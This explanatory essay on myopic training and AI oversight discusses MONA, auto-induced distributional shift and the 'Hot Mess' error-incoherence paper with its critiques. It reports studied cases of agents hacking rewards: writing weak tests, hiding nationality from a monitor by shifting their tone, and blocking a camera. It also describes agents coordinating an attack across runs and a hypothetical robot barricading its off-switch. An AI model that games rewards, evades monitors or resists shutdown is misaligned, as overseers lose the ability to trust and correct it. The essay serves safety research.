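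The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present rewards but none to control later states or rewards. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. The first was the coding task described above, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. With ordinary training, the agent wrote simple tests and programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

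In the second environment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time.

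The agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances with suspicion. Such changes greatly reduced its score, while the MONA agent's score stayed about the same. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it, so the monitor's penalty can't be the main reason it did so. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

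The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. If pushing in one box as intended takes 8 steps, the agent earns 0.92. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in could take 20 steps and earn 1.80. Agents with a long optimization horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic MONA agent did not.

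These experiments show that the method can work, but not how often it would be needed. The researchers designed all three environments to give the agent an incentive to misbehave, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

### The price of relying on an overseer

MONA keeps a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, along with bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they think monitoring is usually enough.

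In an interview, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the researchers, whether such a method could produce AI smarter than people. According to the paper, it could, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. An overseer may recognize a good step that they would never have thought of.

The overseer also has to make predictions without testing them, which is difficult. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through its tone. An overseer who used a simulator like Winfield's to score actions by their simulated results could create the same loophole. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent accordingly is using ordinary reinforcement learning. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*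 reproduces the grid experiment, adds learned approval, and focuses on how far approval can depend on outcomes.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, the coding agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Longer steps create more opportunities for such hacks, so developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

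The paper credits Richard Ngo with an older objection that a network may learn to optimize within its own calculations even if its training is myopic. MONA removes a reason for reinforcement learning to produce long-range schemes, but the network may still get them elsewhere, such as from its earlier training text.

### When an outer loop looks further ahead

A second training process can undo the myopia of the first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

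| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic learner should still defect. If it cooperates, it is sacrificing present reward to improve its own future situation, which myopic training was supposed to prevent.

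A simple learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its earlier cooperation, so it tends to score higher when the learners are compared and to be copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner still adjusted itself only to its immediate reward.

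Myopia sometimes failed even without an outer loop. With Q-learning, another standard algorithm, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90% in three of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly receives −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so it can wrongly credit its current move with the benefit of having cooperated before.

The researchers also built a simulated news service, where showing users a topic increased their interest in it and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further, which can make users easier to predict.

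As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefits of its actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news service. The news service was a toy model in which recommendations changed users by design, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

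The mechanism could operate wherever people select systems by their long-term results. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot to give good single replies, then keeps the version with the most returning users after a month. The company has selected for whatever brings people back, including dependence on the chatbot, even though training never rewarded replies for bringing them back.

### How short steps add up to a long plan

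Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, treats myopia as one case of something broader, in which a system optimizes some effects of its behaviour and ignores others. His example comes from game theory. A player's strategy affects her winnings through the moves she makes, but also through the other players' knowledge of her strategy. Opponents will call a poker player more often if she often bluffs, for instance. In the standard definition of an equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy while taking the others' behaviour as given. She still influences her opponents, but she doesn't optimize that influence.

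A myopic agent still affects the distant future, even though it doesn't choose its actions for those effects. Its steps can form a long plan if something else connects them. For example, an agent might do whatever task a notes file lists next, then write the following task into the file. It could carry out a year-long plan this way without ever looking beyond the present task. MONA relies on this possibility. The overseer teaches the agent to pursue a distant goal by approving steps towards it, so the plan's safety depends on the overseer's judgement.

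Agents can also connect separate runs by passing information to one another. In the Hugging Face break-in, some agents arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended, so the length of one run did not limit what the group could pursue.

*Open Problems in Myopia* describes a more speculative link. An agent that cares only about the present might still serve the aims of its earlier versions, because it concludes that it would not exist if it did not defer to them. The paper also points out that a myopic agent's safety depends on its goal. An agent that wants to delete as many files as possible in the next minute is dangerous despite its short horizon.

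### Accidents or wrong goals

Even a system trained on long tasks may not pursue anything consistently enough to carry out a harmful plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models on the same questions many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the average result, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Suppose a robot should stop at a line. If it stops 9, 10 and 11 centimetres past the line on three attempts, it consistently overshoots. Its average error is 10 centimetres, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance is about 0.7. If it stops 10 centimetres short, then on the line, then 10 centimetres past it, its errors cancel out, so its bias is 0, but its variance is about 67.

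The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is below 1% for the first robot and 100% for the second. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at each question or task. Sonnet 4, for example, responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

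In all these tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions explain part of this, because models reason longer about them. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had less uniform effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more variable errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

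Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their reasons are that making any complex system pursue one goal consistently takes a lot of training, and that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

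Averaging several answers is one way to reduce error. If squared bias is 100 and variance is 300, variance accounts for 75% of the error. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 30, or 23% of the remaining error. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a database.

They make an exception for badly chosen rewards. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model should pursue it more reliably, so they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

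### Objections to the accident reading

The measure gives the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, yet it almost always does what it is trying to do. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

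RobertM also complains that the paper basically assumes models aren't deceptive. A model that behaved well during tests and pursued another goal later would show little bias in those tests. Benchmarks with known right answers are poorly suited to detecting a hidden goal, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits what they can measure about such goals.

The comparison of long and short attempts also has a weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one, which can support only a few. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

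Variable errors can also have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three. An agent may lose track of a warning it read earlier, never check for a danger it could have found, or recognize the danger and act wrongly anyway. The paper proposes repeating the warning just before the decision, or prompting the agent to look for more information, and seeing which failures disappear. Its prediction that lost warnings explain most of the variance is untested. The experiment would still be more useful than another overall score, because each cause needs a different remedy.

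The behavior of the Hugging Face agents is hard to explain as an accident. Most of those active on the message board joined the attack, which looks more like bias than variance, although they influenced one another and so were not independent attempts. Their interest in the scoring also fits the researchers' warning about reward hacking much better than the comparison to a distracted power plant operator.

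Variable errors would not make a system harmless either. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023 and co-wrote the 2026 paper, suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence of another is still five times as effective.

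### Deliberate and accidental harm

A short horizon affects the mopping robot's two risks differently. A far-sighted robot may gain by barricading its off-switch, but under MONA doing so would bring no reward unless the overseer approved of it, so training would not favour it. This improves safety without requiring the overseer to notice a hidden motive.

MONA does not give the same protection to a resident who slips on the wet floor. The fall comes a minute after the robot mops the doorway, so the mopping step still receives its full reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for falls could trace the fall back to the mopping and teach the robot to wait. MONA deliberately prevents this, so the robot learns to wait only if the overseer foresees the risk to the resident and disapproves of the mopping. An overseer could learn from past accidents, but then the approval would again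 depend partly on outcomes.

Approval partly addresses Wiener's worry that machines act faster than people can understand them, because the overseer gives it during training and can spend days researching a single step if necessary. But the trained robot then acts at full speed, in kitchens the overseer has never seen, and may still make a random mistake at a step that training got right on average. Safeguards against these accidents have to work while the machine is running. Replit's separation of test databases from live ones does this, no matter how far ahead the agent plans.
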